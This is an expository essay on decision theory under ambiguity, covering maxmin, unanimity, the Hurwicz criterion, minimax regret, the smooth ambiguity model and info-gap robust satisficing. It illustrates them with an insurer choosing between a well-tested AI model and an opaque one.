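The mixture is attractive as a hedge, because one ticket's uncertainty cancels the other's. Mixing with a fixed payment hedges nothing, so Gilboa and Schmeidler require independence only when the third option is the same in every state, a condition they call *certainty independence*. Under their sixth axiom, *uncertainty aversion*, a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either. An insurer could hedge by dividing its claims between opaque models from two suppliers, provided that one tends to do well in the conditions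 where the other fails, which would not be true of two copies of the same model.

According to the theorem, a person's preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when there is a utility function and a set of priors such that the person ranks options by their lowest expected utility across the set. The preferences determine the set uniquely. If they also satisfy the full independence axiom, the set contains a single prior and the rule becomes ordinary expected utility.

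Certainty independence has an odd consequence for pilot schemes. Mixing a model with a fixed payment is like using the model for a small share of claims while the income from the rest stays fixed. So an insurer that prefers W to C for all its claims must also prefer W for a trial on 1% of them, or on any smaller share, unless it expects to learn something from the trial. Gilboa and Marinacci describe a later theory by Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini that relaxes the axiom for this kind of reason. When most of the outcome is fixed, little uncertainty is left, and a person might reasonably rank the options differently than at full scale.

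### Why the upper bound decides

Only the top of Model C's range affects its score. If the upper bound on p is 9%, C scores 55 and wins, and if it is 10%, the two models tie. An insurer whose range runs from 0% to 11% gives C the same score of 45 as one whose range runs from 10.9% to 11%, although the first has far more reason to hope that C is the better model.

Widening the range can lower C's score but never raise it. If a critic persuades the board that nobody can exclude a probability of 30%, C's score falls to −50. Under complete ignorance, p could be anything up to 100%, and C scores −400. The insurer would then choose a new model only if its benefit exceeded 550, over nine times that of Model W. If C's failure costs L, the insurer chooses C only if the upper bound on p is below 50/L, which is 0.1% for a loss of 50,000. So anyone who can describe a large enough disaster can block any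 new model by arguing that a tiny chance of it remains.

The same argument applies to old models, but people seldom use it there. Suppose the insurer also doubts its 2% figure for Model W and thinks the true probability could be as high as 7%. W's lowest value is then 60 − 0.07 × 500 = 25, the same as C's, and any further doubt about W gives C the higher lowest value. The choice also depends on the alternative. An insurer that has no Model W and would otherwise use no model, for a value of 0, should adopt C as long as the upper bound is below 20%. Sunstein makes a broader point about regulation, that eliminating the worst cases AI might cause would also mean giving up extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Precautions can also create uncertain dangers of their own.

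One way to limit the veto is to admit only credible threats. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, whose defence of precaution Sunstein discusses, accepts maximin only when the outcomes are in some sense "realistic". But as Sunstein notes, anyone who dismisses an outcome as unrealistic has assigned it a probability, at least roughly. Gardiner's condition seems sensible, but it requires someone to judge the probabilities before the calculation begins, when the judgement is harder to see.

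### Does the set describe evidence or attitude?

The insurer could try to choose the set objectively by applying the 5% test to its record. It would then switch to C after 29 years without a loss. But 5% is only a convention. An insurer that drops values of p at 20% would switch after 16 clean years, and one that drops them at 1% would wait for 44. In the thirtieth clean year, these insurers would not all use the same model, despite having the same evidence and the same rule. Gilboa and colleagues accept that what counts as hard evidence is ultimately subjective, and they compare it to choosing a significance level.

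The theorem does not settle the matter either, because it recovers the set from a person's choices. Schmeidler used the example of a coin that nobody has tested. Suppose someone who values money linearly will pay up to 40 for a ticket that pays 100 if the coin lands heads, and up to 40 for the same ticket on tails. If she follows maxmin, her priors for heads range from 40% to 60%. Yet her evidence does not rule out a coin that always lands heads. We can't tell from her bets whether she thinks heavily biased coins are too rare to consider, or has considered them and decided not to be very cautious.

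Gilboa and Marinacci conclude that information and attitude are "inextricably intertwined" in the set of probabilities. Nehring (2016) is more sceptical about what can be learned from such theorems. He argues that a representation theorem is a compact redescription of behaviour, and that formal inference alone cannot lead from data about behaviour to what lies behind it. That seems right, so an organisation cannot use the theorem to show that its range of odds is a finding about the AI model.

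An organisation can still try to keep the two apart. Gajdos, Hayashi and colleagues (2008), in *Attitude toward imprecise information*, start from the set that the information allows and let the decision maker act on a smaller one, which they get by shrinking the first set towards its centre. The degree of aversion to imprecision, ε, runs from 0 to 1, and the score becomes

ε × (lowest expected utility in the full set) + (1 − ε) × (expected utility at the centre).

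The centre of Model C's range is 8%, where its expected value is 60. Its score is 25ε + 60(1 − ε), or 60 − 35ε, and it beats Model W when ε is below 2/7, about 0.29. At ε = 2/7, the insurer acts as if p lay between 6% and 10%. The formula reduces to maxmin over the full range when ε = 1 and to ordinary expected utility at 8% when ε = 0.

The practical advantage is that a board could ask its analysts for the range and choose ε itself. Two directors who disagree about Model C could then find out whether they disagree about the evidence or about how cautious to be. The weak point is the centre, which depends on the shape of the set, regardless of which values are more credible. The second-order weights in the original example gave an average of 3.6%, less than half the centre of 8%. Extending the range to 25% moves the centre to 13%, even if everyone thinks 25% very unlikely.

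### Unanimity, and how it leads to maxmin

The insurer could instead admit that it cannot rank the two models on its evidence. Bewley's 1986 discussion paper *Knightian Decision Theory* dropped the assumption that people can compare every pair of options. Under its *unanimity rule*, one option is better than another only if it has the higher expected utility under every distribution in the set. Model C has higher expected utility than W when p is below 10% and lower when p is above 10%, so neither is better under this rule.

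Since people must still do something, Bewley added an assumption of inertia, under which they keep the status quo unless they prefer an alternative. The choice then depends on history. Two insurers with the same evidence and goals will each keep the model they already use, even if one uses W and the other uses C. An insurer with no model could adopt either, because both are worth more than 0 across the whole range, and it would then keep the one it adopted. Gilboa and Marinacci think inertia may describe organisations rather well, but they say many people consider it less than rational. The set of priors also still reflects attitude to uncertainty under the unanimity rule. *Knightian decision theory and econometric inferences* (Bewley, 2011) defines a standardised degree of uncertainty aversion and assigns a set of priors to each degree.

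Gilboa and colleagues connect unanimity to maxmin by distinguishing two kinds of rationality. A choice is *objectively rational* if the decision maker can convince others that it is right, and *subjectively rational* if others cannot convince the decision maker that it is wrong. They represent objective rationality with the unanimity rule, which leaves many pairs of options unranked. The subjective ranking must cover every pair, because the decision maker has to choose.

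Two conditions link objectively and subjectively rational preferences. *Consistency* requires that an objectively rational preference also be a subjectively rational one. Under *Caution*, the decision maker should choose an option with known odds over one with unknown odds if there is no objective case that the uncertain option is at least as good. In the example of the two models, no argument from the evidence can show that C is at least as good as W, so by Caution the insurer should choose W.

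The conditions also imply that an uncertain option is worth exactly its lowest expected utility. Suppose the insurer can choose between Model C and a fixed payment. A payment of 24 is less than C's expected value at every p in the range, so by Consistency the insurer should take C. A payment of 26 is more than C is worth at p = 15%, so there is no objective case for C, and by Caution the insurer should take the payment. Model C is therefore worth 25 to this insurer. The same reasoning applies to every option, and comparing options by these values is the maxmin rule.

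This is probably the clearest account of what a maxmin insurer has to believe. Most people would accept Consistency, but Gilboa and colleagues call Caution much more demanding, and Caution places the burden of proof on the opaque model. An organisation could instead place the burden on the known model, and choose C unless the evidence showed that W was at least as good. Reversing the argument about payments would then make C worth 95. The evidence is the same in both cases, so anyone who defends maxmin needs a reason for placing the burden on the opaque model.

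### The Hurwicz criterion

Instead of placing the whole burden on one side, the insurer could compromise. In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed scoring an option by a weighted average of its worst and best cases. Later theorists applied the idea to the lowest and highest expected utilities in a set of priors. If α is the weight on the worst case, Model C scores

25α + 95(1 − α) = 95 − 70α,

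while Model W scores 50 at any weight. The scores are equal at α = 45/70, so the insurer should pick C unless it gives the worst case more than about 0.64 of the weight. With α = 1 the criterion is the same as maxmin.

Hurwicz designed the criterion for cases in which the evidence is too sparse to support any probabilities, so his version applies to outcomes. C wins on that version at every weight, because its best outcome (100 against 60) and its worst (−400 against −440) are both better than W's. So the case for W depends entirely on knowing that its loss is rare.

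Like maxmin, the criterion ignores everything between the extremes. A set in which p is 1%, 2% or 15% gives C the same score as one in which p is 1%, 14% or 15%. Hurwicz had an argument for this, which *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) presents in simplified form. The argument assumes that no state of the world counts for more than another, so relabelling the states makes no difference. It also assumes that two states can be treated as one when neither option distinguishes between them. Suppose one option pays 0, 0 and 100 in three states, and another pays 100, 100 and 0. If the first two states are merged, the first option pays 0 and 100 and the second pays 100 and 0, so they are equally good. But relabelling the three original states turns the second option into one that pays 0, 100 and 100. So an option that pays 100 in one state is exactly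 as good as one that pays 100 in that state and another.

That conclusion is hard to accept, and it contradicts the principle that an option is better if it is never worse and sometimes better. Even the post's author, who likes Hurwicz's approach, now considers the focus on best and worst cases too restrictive. The argument is best read as a warning against refusing to use any probabilities, because without them there is no principled way to give the middle cases any weight.

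*Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst* (2024) presents a related rule that doesn't require choosing α. It ranks one option above another only if the first has both a higher maximum and a higher minimum expected utility. Model C has the higher maximum and Model W the higher minimum, so this rule leaves them unranked, as unanimity does.

### Minimax regret

Savage suggested another approach for cases without agreed probabilities, which is to choose the option with the smallest maximum *regret*, meaning how far its payoff can fall short of the best one available. If p is 1%, an insurer that chose W gets 50 when it could have had 95, a regret of 45. If p is 15%, an insurer that chose C gets 25 when it could have had 50, a regret of 25. These are the largest possible regrets for W and C, so by this rule the insurer should choose C.

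Both ends of the range affect the choice under this rule. If the upper bound rises, C remains the choice until that bound reaches 19%, where C's largest regret equals W's at 45. If the lower bound rises from 1% to 5%, W's largest regret falls to 25 and the models tie. Good news about Model C therefore strengthens the case for choosing it, which is not always true under maxmin.

The drawback is that the ranking of two options can depend on a third. Suppose the insurer could also build a team of human adjusters, worth 20 if p is 1% and 80 if p is 15%, with its value rising linearly in between. The team is worth more when C is unreliable because rivals whose copies of C had failed would pay for its help. At p = 15% the team is now the best choice, so C's largest regret rises to 55, while W's is still 45 and the team's is 75. The insurer therefore switches from C to W, even though it doesn't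 choose the team. Under maxmin the team scores 20 and has no effect on the choice between W and C.

*Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (Stoye, 2011) uses this dependence to detect ambiguity from choices. *Maximin Safety* (2015) explains that, by an axiom of minimax regret, adding or removing options that would never be strictly the best does not affect the ranking of the others. The adjusters matter because they would be the best choice if p were high. A manager who wants a particular model could still sometimes get it by adding a suitable proposal to the list, so an organisation that uses regret should probably settle the list of options first.

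| Rule | Model W | Model C | Choice | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin | 50 | 25 | W | An upper bound on p below 10% |
| Unanimity | Better if p is above 10% | Better if p is below 10% | Neither; keep the status quo | A range entirely on one side of 10% |
| Hurwicz | 50 | 95 − 70α | C if α is below about 0.64 | A larger weight on the worst case |
| Minimax regret | Largest regret 45 | Largest regret 25 | C | An upper bound on p above 19% |

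### What the guarantee is worth

The best argument for maxmin is that it guarantees a minimum expected value without requiring anyone to invent weights for how likely 1% is compared with 15%. As long as the true probability is in the range, an insurer that chooses W has an expected value of 50, whereas with C it can be sure only of 25. This is useful when the decision makers answer to people who would choose different weights, such as customers or a regulator.

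However, this guarantee is limited. It applies to expected value, so a year with Model W can still end at −440, and it fails if the true probability lies outside the chosen set. Minimax regret also gives a guarantee without weights. An insurer that chooses C will never have an expected value more than 25 below the best available. A supporter of maxmin therefore has to explain why the insurer should care more about its lowest expected value than about its largest shortfall.

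The political philosopher John Rawls offered such an explanation for maximin, and Sunstein applies it to regulation. The rule makes most sense when the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares very little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and could hardly accept the worst outcomes of the alternatives. In the example, only the first condition comes close to being met. Model C could be worth 45 more than Model W, and its worst outcome is slightly better than W's. But if C's failure would bankrupt the insurer, and the 50 from W were all the insurer needed, the case for W would be strong.

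Critics find the rule trivial under such favourable conditions, since anyone would accept a tiny loss to avoid a possible catastrophe. Sunstein takes this objection seriously because real precautions usually require some sacrifice. He suggests asking how bad the worst case is compared with the other bad outcomes, and what the chooser loses by avoiding it. People can often answer both questions roughly even when they can't estimate the probabilities.

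The main objection to maxmin is that it ignores how plausible the worst case is. With the original second-order weights, p has a 10% chance of being 15%, and Model C is worth 82 on average. If that chance falls to 0.1% and the other 9.9 percentage points move to p = 1%, the average rises to about 89, but the maxmin score stays at 25. Gilboa and Marinacci report the complaint that maxmin seems "almost paranoid", as if nature would choose the probability to spite the decision maker.

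They reply that the set in the theorem need not include everything the evidence allows. Someone who finds 15% far-fetched may act on a smaller set and still satisfy the axioms. This is a fair defence of the axioms, but it doesn't help a board much in choosing the set. With three candidate values, Model C scores 25 if the board includes 15% and 75 if it leaves it out. A slight difference in plausibility can therefore decide whether a value counts fully or not at all.

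The theory of Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini is more gradual. It adds a penalty to the expected utility under each distribution before taking the minimum, so an implausible distribution affects the choice only if its consequences are bad enough. Suppose the insurer keeps the range of 1% to 15% but adds 3 points for every percentage point of p above 5%. Model C's minimum is still at 15%, but its score there is now 25 + 30 = 55, which narrowly beats Model W. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) modifies minimax regret in a similar way by giving each distribution a weight. But someone has to choose the penalty, and at 2 points instead of 3 the insurer would choose Model W again. An insurer that answers the objection this way needs numbers for how seriously to take each probability, which maxmin was supposed to make unnecessary.

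## Smooth ambiguity: weighing how plausible each set of odds is

An insurer that needs numbers for how seriously to take each probability could build its decision rule around those numbers from the start. The *smooth ambiguity model*, which economists have applied widely, is a rule of this kind. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, score an option f as

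V(f) = E_μ[φ(E_π[u(f)])].

In the formula, the function u gives the utility of each outcome, and π is one distribution from the set of priors, so E_π[u(f)] is the option's expected utility if π is right. Model C has three of these expected utilities, 95, 75 and 25, one for each value of p that the insurer takes as representative. The function φ (phi) turns each of them into a score, and E_μ averages the scores using the second-order weights μ (mu). *Three Layers of Uncertainty* (Aydogan, Berger and colleagues, 2022) calls the randomness within a given distribution "risk" and the uncertainty about which distribution is right "model ambiguity".

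If φ is a straight line, the insurer averages the expected utilities, values Model C at 82 and chooses it. The insurer is ambiguity averse if φ is concave, meaning that it rises more and more slowly. Suppose two equally credible analysts estimate a model's expected utility, one at 40 and the other at 60. A drop from 50 to 40 then lowers the score more than a rise from 50 to 60 increases it, so this model scores lower than one with a known expected utility of 50. Klibanoff and colleagues define ambiguity aversion as a dislike of such spread in expected utilities, just as economists define risk aversion as a dislike of spread in payoffs.

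An early draft by Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002) gives the example of a manager who hears different probabilities of success from several experts. The manager might think there is a 20% chance that one of them is the best informed, but treat that 20% more cautiously than a 20% chance in a lottery. The same caution leads to the usual choices in the version of Ellsberg's urn used earlier, where thirty balls are black and the other sixty are red or yellow. If someone thinks those sixty are equally likely to be all red or all yellow, bet II, which pays on red, has a chance of winning of either 0 or 2/3. The average is 1/3, the same as for bet I, but a cautious person prefers bet I because its chance is fixed at 1/3. They prefer bet IV to bet III for the same reason.

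### The two models again

A common choice for φ is φ(x) = −exp(−ax), where a larger a means more aversion. With a = 0.05, the scores for Model C are

p = 1%: −exp(−0.05 × 95) = −0.00865

p = 5%: −exp(−0.05 × 75) = −0.02352

p = 15%: −exp(−0.05 × 25) = −0.28650

and the weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give

V(C) = −(0.6 × 0.00865 + 0.3 × 0.02352 + 0.1 × 0.28650) = −0.0409.

Model W has an expected value of 50 whatever p is, so V(W) = −exp(−0.05 × 50) = −0.0821. C has the higher score, −0.0409, so the insurer should choose it. A known expected value of −ln(0.0409)/0.05, or about 64, would give the same score as C. This is 18 below C's average of 82 because the insurer is averse to ambiguity. The bad case has only a tenth of the weight but contributes 70% of the total in the brackets.

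| a | Worth of Model C | Weight on p = 15% at which W becomes the better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no aversion) | 82 | 56% |
| 0.02 | 76 | 43% |
| 0.05 | 64 | 25% |
| 0.09 | 50 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 48 | 8% |

The choice changes from C to W when a is just above 0.09. The last column assumes that any extra weight on 15% comes from the weight on 1%. A board may find that column easier to discuss than a, because directors can ask whether they think there is a one in four chance that the model is as bad as 15%.

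These figures assume that W's 2% is certain. If the insurer thinks there is a 10% chance that W's true figure is 7%, then W is worth only 42 at a = 0.1, and C, worth 48, is again the better choice. An organisation that penalises doubt about the new model but not about the old one will therefore get the wrong answer from the rule.

### How maxmin appears as a limit

The smooth rule uses the weights to represent the insurer's view of the odds and φ to represent its attitude to not knowing them. Two directors can agree on the weights and use different values of a. If one later changes her mind about the evidence, she changes her weights and keeps her a. Maxmin, which scores an option by its lowest expected utility across a set of possible odds, combines the view of the odds and the attitude to not knowing them in the choice of that set.

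As a grows, the worst case dominates the average. Model C is worth about 27 at a = 1, and this value approaches its maxmin score of 25 as a increases further. Klibanoff and colleagues proved the general result that, with the weights fixed, the ranking approaches the maxmin ranking as ambiguity aversion goes to infinity. Maxmin over everything the evidence allows is therefore an extreme attitude, and an organisation can be averse to ambiguity without going that far.

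The difference is clearest when the worst case is far-fetched. If the weight on 15% falls to 0.1%, as in the earlier objection to maxmin, C's maxmin score stays the same, but its value under the smooth rule at a = 0.1 rises from 48 to 81.

But a critic can still have something like the veto that maxmin gives if a is high. Suppose the board accepts a one in a thousand chance that p is 30%, where C is worth −50. This lowers C's average by only 0.15. At a = 0.05, C's worth falls from 64 to 59 and the board still chooses C, but at a = 0.09 it falls from 50 to about 25. The exponential φ penalises very bad cases so heavily that a guess about an unlikely one can determine the board's choice.

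### Choosing a

An organisation can estimate a by asking its decision makers about simple bets. For example, it could ask the board what known expected value it would accept in place of a project that one analyst values at 0 and an equally credible analyst values at 100. An answer of 28 implies that a is about 0.02, 14 implies 0.05, and 8 implies 0.09. So a board that rejects Model C with the original weights should also accept a known expected value of about 8 in place of a project worth 50 on average. If the board finds that absurd, ambiguity aversion does not justify its choice of W, though a different view of the weights still might.

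The stakes in the question should resemble those in the real decision. If the analysts say 40 and 60 instead, a board with a = 0.09 would accept about 46, which sounds quite moderate. The value of a also depends on the units, so it would be a thousand times smaller if the insurer counted in pounds instead of thousands of pounds. If the board is risk averse, somebody has to measure that first, or a will include its dislike of risk.

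In *Characterizing ambiguity attitudes using model uncertainty*, Berger and Bosetti (2020) measured both attitudes together in an experiment. They found decreasing absolute ambiguity aversion, meaning that a given spread in expected values bothers people less when all the values are higher. The exponential φ cannot represent this, because adding the same amount to every outcome never changes how it ranks the options.

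They also found that relative ambiguity aversion is constant, which fits φ(x) = x^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where γ is the degree of aversion. With this function, Models W and C are nearly tied at γ = 4. If the insurer also has a secure income of 100, C is ahead by about 24 at the same γ. A richer organisation should therefore be more willing to take the opaque model, which seems reasonable. However, this function works only for positive expected values, and C's reaches zero when p is 20%.

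### Choosing the weights

In principle, bets can reveal the weights too. If someone would exchange a prize that depends on p being 15% for a lottery with a known 10% chance, we learn something about the weight they give to 15%, once we allow for their ambiguity aversion. But nobody can settle such a bet, because nobody sees p. Klibanoff and colleagues suggest instead using checkable events that correspond to each distribution. For example, an insurer could ask about the result of a planned audit, if it has decided beforehand which value of p each result would support.

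Expert judgement is easier to obtain. If three specialists give 1%, 5% and 15%, the insurer can weight each estimate by its confidence in the specialist who gave it. But if the specialists have read the same test results, counting them as three separate sources gives those results too much influence.

The record of earlier models is a third source. Suppose the insurer looks back at ten models whose risks were vague when it bought them, and judges that six turned out to have risks near 1%, three near 5% and one near 15%. That would justify the original weights if the new model is the same sort of product. But ten is a small sample. If one model in ten has a risk as high as 15%, there is a 35% chance that a group of ten contains none, so finding none in the record would not justify a weight of zero.

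Errors in the weights matter more as aversion increases. At a = 0.1, halving the weight on 15% raises C from 48 to 54 and reverses the choice. At a = 0.05, the same change leaves C well ahead.

Once the insurer uses Model C, it can update the weights by Bayes' rule. A loss in the first year changes them to about 17%, 42% and 42%. An insurer that averages would still keep C, but one with a = 0.05 would value it at 41 and switch to W. Even at a = 0.02, W would be slightly ahead. Ambiguity aversion can therefore make an organisation give up a model much sooner, even if it has little effect on the first choice.

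Updating can also lead the insurer to abandon its plans. Suppose a = 0.015 and the insurer is planning two years of use. Before the first year, a plan to switch to W after a first-year loss is worth 146.1, and a plan to keep C whatever happens is worth 145.0. But after a loss, C is worth 51.5 for the second year and W only 50, so the insurer keeps C. The plan to switch helps most if p is 15%, when both years are likely to go badly, and the insurer gives that case more weight when it considers both years together. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022), in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, derive the condition under which the smooth rule avoids such reversals.

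### Why not just average the weights?

Anyone who can assign the three weights can use them to average the three probabilities, get 3.6%, and act as a plain Bayesian. It is not obvious why they should be more cautious than someone who faces a known 3.6% risk.

The smooth rule does distinguish the two cases. Suppose the supplier picks at random from ten versions of Model C, and everyone knows that six have a p of 1%, three have 5% and one has 15%. The insurer then faces a known risk of 3.6% and should value C at 82, whatever its value of a. If the weights are only the insurer's judgement, it may value C at 64.

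People seem to make this distinction on purpose. In Berger and Bosetti's *Ellsberg re-revisited*, most subjects combined two stages of probability correctly when both were objective, but not when the second was subjective. In *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?*, they put similar choices to 80 policymakers at the Paris climate conference. One urn had unknown contents, which two experts assessed differently. The policymakers were generally ambiguity averse, and the aversion did not necessarily come from an inability to combine probabilities. This is good evidence against dismissing the aversion as a mistake in arithmetic, but it does not show that the extra caution is rational, which depends on wider arguments about Bayesian choice.

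The disagreement has a limited effect on the choice between Models W and C. Up to a = 0.09, the smooth rule and plain averaging both rank C above W.

A second objection is that the weights may be as arbitrary as a single prior. If the insurer is unsure whether p is 5%, it is probably also unsure whether that value deserves a weight of 0.3. It could then give weights to the possible weights, and so on without end. The insurer can stop this regress by treating the weights as ordinary beliefs about which distribution is true. That helps only if there is a true distribution, and the insurer still has to justify the numbers.

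### Epstein's urns

In *A Paradox for the "Smooth Ambiguity" Model of Preference*, Epstein (2010) questioned whether the rule separates beliefs from attitudes. He imagined an urn with three balls, one labeled r and the other two labeled b or g in an unknown mix. A ball drawn from this urn determines the contents of a second urn, which also has three balls, one of them always red. The other two are one blue and one green if the draw is r, both blue if it is b, and both green if it is g.

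People who dislike ambiguity should make Ellsberg's choices with both urns. If anything, they should be more averse with the first, because they know nothing about its mix of b and g, whereas the second gives blue at least a 1/9 chance. But Klibanoff and colleagues assume as an axiom that people use expected utility when they bet on which distribution is right. In Epstein's setup, bets on the first urn are bets of this kind, so the axiom rules out Ellsberg's choices for that urn.

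Epstein then enlarged the first urn to 90 balls, 30 of them r, and compared two situations. In one, people know nothing about how the other 60 divide between b and g. In the other, they know that at least 20 are b and at least 20 are g. A bet on blue from the second urn should be more attractive in the second situation, because there is less ambiguity. But b and g are equally likely in both situations, so on Epstein's reading the weights are the same, and only a change in φ can explain the different choices. If so, φ is not a stable trait of the person. Epstein therefore saw no justification for how finance researchers had been using choices about urns to set φ for asset markets. The objection applies equally to a board that sets a using choices about hypothetical analysts and then uses it for AI models.

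Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2012), in *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, replied that Epstein had left out part of what people know. They described each outcome by the draws from both urns and assigned the weights to the possible contents of the first urn. In their version, that urn holds six balls. Two are r, and the other four can be split between b and g in five ways. A concave φ now produces Ellsberg's choices with both urns, and stronger aversion with the first. Learning that there is at least one b and one g rules out two of the five mixes, which changes the weights but not φ.

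Epstein had partly anticipated this answer, and objected that nobody could refute the axiom if its defenders can always add to the description. Klibanoff and colleagues replied that the description should include all the relevant information the person has, and that one can decide what that includes before seeing any choices.

The reply seems to answer the examples. But it leaves the user of the rule with more work, because an insurer that lists only three values of p may have left out what it knows about where they came from. It also doesn't show that people are as averse to ambiguity about AI models as they are to ambiguity about urns. That is an empirical question, which is a reason to ask the board about cases close to the actual decision.

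### Splitting the work between two opaque models

In Epstein's other example, which is directly useful to a buyer, two people who have never been in contact each fill an urn with 50 balls, each red or blue. Epstein thought that an ambiguity-averse person would see no benefit in splitting a bet between the urns, since neither hedges the other. Maxmin implies the same, because both urns could have the worst mix of colors for the bettor. Klibanoff and colleagues thought splitting was sensible for the same reason that diversifying between independent risks is, and they cited an experiment that supported their view.

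Suppose a second supplier offers a model with the same benefit, loss and weights as C, and the two values of p are independent. If the insurer gives each model half the claims, so that each carries half the benefit and half the possible loss, the maxmin score is still 25. Under the smooth rule with the exponential φ, splitting the claims has the same effect as halving a. At a = 0.1, either model alone is worth 48 and loses to W, but the combination is worth 64 and beats it. The gain disappears if the two models have the same faults, for instance because both suppliers built on the same underlying model.

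### Could anyone discover the true odds?

Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, gave the smooth rule a new foundation that avoids bets on which distribution is right. They start from preferences between ordinary options and require the set of priors to be *identifiable*. This means that some observable feature of the world would reveal, with probability 1, which distribution is the true one. If k(ω) is the distribution that one would infer from the full state of the world ω, the condition is

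p({ω : k(ω) = p}) = 1 for every p in the set,

where p stands for a whole distribution, not just the chance of a loss. With endless draws from an urn, k is the long-run frequency of each colour. With a single draw, it could be the contents of the urn, if someone opens it afterwards.

Their main axiom concerns the events that satisfy the sure-thing principle for a particular person. These events act as her hypotheses, because she can consider her choice separately for when each one is true and when it is false. If she prefers option f to option g under every hypothesis, mixing both with a third option must not reverse her preference. She satisfies this axiom and five more standard ones exactly when she follows an identifiable version of the smooth rule.

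Denti and Pomatto also proved that, unless she is neutral to ambiguity, her choices then determine both the weights and φ, apart from the scale of φ. So an observer could in principle tell a pessimistic board from an ambiguity-averse one. They show in a supplement that the result fails for maxmin, where quite different sets of possible distributions can produce the same choices. The theorem assumes weights spread over a continuum of distributions, so a list of three values for p is a simplification.

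In principle, the condition can hold for the rare failures of a new AI model, because it depends only on what the decision maker thinks unlimited evidence would reveal. If the insurer could run Model C for thousands of years on the same kind of claims, the frequency of losses would reveal p. In practice, the insurer will see only a few draws before the supplier replaces the model, and if the claims change in the meantime, there may be no fixed p for the frequency to approach.

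The condition can also be met without repetition. Denti and Pomatto give the example of a new virus, where the chance of an epidemic depends on facts such as how the virus spreads and how long people stay infectious. The insurer could try to tie p to facts about the model in the same way. Perhaps p is 15% if a common policy wording makes the model ignore payment limits, 5% if only a rare wording does, and 1% otherwise. An audit could then show which case is true, and the insurer would weight each value of p by how probable it thinks the corresponding finding is.

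This works if the insurer can name the faults that would matter, which is harder with an opaque model. Denti and Pomatto accept that a policymaker facing an unfamiliar and complex issue may have no idea which facts would resolve the ambiguity, and they suggest that maxmin may be less demanding in such cases. An insurer in that position can still guess the weights and calculate V, but it doesn't know what finding would show the guess was wrong.

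## Robust satisficing: securing a good-enough result

An insurer that cannot defend its weights may still know what it needs from a model, such as covering the payments on a loan or delivering a saving it has promised its owners. In *robust satisficing*, the decision maker uses such a requirement to set a good-enough result, then picks the option that secures it under the widest range of error in the estimates.

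Herbert Simon introduced the word "satisficing" in the 1950s for accepting an adequate option because people lack the time and mental capacity to find the best one. Robust satisficers accept an adequate option because their information may be too poor to show which one is best. Their rule comes mainly from *info-gap theory* and *robust decision-making*. Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed info-gap theory, which grew out of research on mechanical reliability, according to Technion's *Info-gap Theory of Decision*. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, developed robust decision-making for long-term planning.

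### Info-gap theory and the margin for error

*Lecture Notes on Robustness and Opportuneness* (Ben-Haim, 2020) begins with a beam supported at both ends. An engineer has estimated the load on the beam but does not know how far off the estimate might be. The beam fails if the bending moment exceeds a critical value. Ben-Haim calculates the largest error in the estimate at which the beam still cannot fail, wherever along the beam the extra load falls. The engineer can use this figure to compare designs without estimating how likely a heavy load is.

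The general theory replaces the load with any uncertain quantity. U(h) is the set of values that lie within an error of h from the best estimate. At h = 0 it contains only the estimate, and it grows as h rises, with no upper limit. The robustness of an option for a target r is

ĥ(r) = the largest h at which the option's lowest value across U(h) is at least r.

To apply this to the two models, the insurer needs a best estimate of each failure probability and a scale for how wrong that estimate might be. It might base the scales on how far off earlier estimates of the same kind were. Suppose the estimates are 2% for Model W and 3% for Model C, with error scales of 0.5 and 4 percentage points. Earlier versions of the example treated W's 2% as exact. At an h of 1, W's failure probability can be as high as 2.5% and C's as high as 7%. At an h of 2, the limits are 3% and 11%.

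Each model does worst at the highest probability that h allows, so the formulas are

W: ĥ(r) = ((60 − r)/500 − 0.02)/0.005

C: ĥ(r) = ((100 − r)/500 − 0.03)/0.04

The first term inside the brackets is the highest failure probability at which the model still meets the target. Subtracting the estimate gives the margin for error, and dividing by the scale makes the two margins comparable.

| Target r | Robustness of W | Robustness of C | More robust |
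|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 8 | 2.75 | W |
| 40 | 4 | 2.25 | W |
| 45 | 2 | 2 | Tie |
| 50 | 0 | 1.75 | C |
| 60 | Target out of reach | 1.25 | C |

At a target of 40, the insurer should choose W, although C's estimated value is 85 and W's is only 50. At a target of 50, it should choose C, because W would miss the target if its failure rate were slightly above 2%. So a robust satisficer is not consistently averse to ambiguity, since raising the target can switch its choice from the model with known odds to the one whose estimated value is well above the target.

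The error scales matter as much as the target. In percentage points, C always has the larger margin. At a target of 40, C's failure probability can exceed its estimate by 9 points before C misses the target, while W's can exceed its estimate by only 2. W is more robust at that target only because the insurer treats a 4-point error in C's estimate as comparable to a half-point error in W's. If C's scale were below 2.25 points, C would be more robust there too.

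Ben-Haim notes that robustness falls as the target becomes more demanding and reaches zero when the target equals the estimated result. A manager who promises the board 85 from Model C because that is the best estimate has therefore left no margin for error. Ben-Haim also defines a counterpart to robustness, *opportuneness*, as the smallest error at which a windfall becomes possible. Model C could be worth 95 if its estimate were too high by half of its error scale, whereas W cannot be worth more than 60 however wrong its estimate is.

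Ben-Haim (2018), in *Positivism and Its Limitations for Strategic Intelligence*, gives a hypothetical case with the same structure. The United States can help India build up either its navy or its army to limit China's power at sea. The naval build-up has the better predicted result, but China might respond by greatly expanding its own navy. The army build-up has a worse predicted result but is less uncertain, so an analyst who needs only an adequate result may prefer it. Ben-Haim also applied the idea in a 2012 article (abstract in Technion's *Foundations and Philosophy*) on choosing between a conventional technology and a promising but more uncertain one.

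### Who sets the target?

Since the curves cross at 45, whoever sets the target can control the choice. Ben-Haim allows the target to be as modest or as ambitious as one likes, though a more ambitious target is less robust. A manager who wants Model C can propose a target of 50, while a colleague who wants W can propose 40, and neither figure will sound unreasonable.

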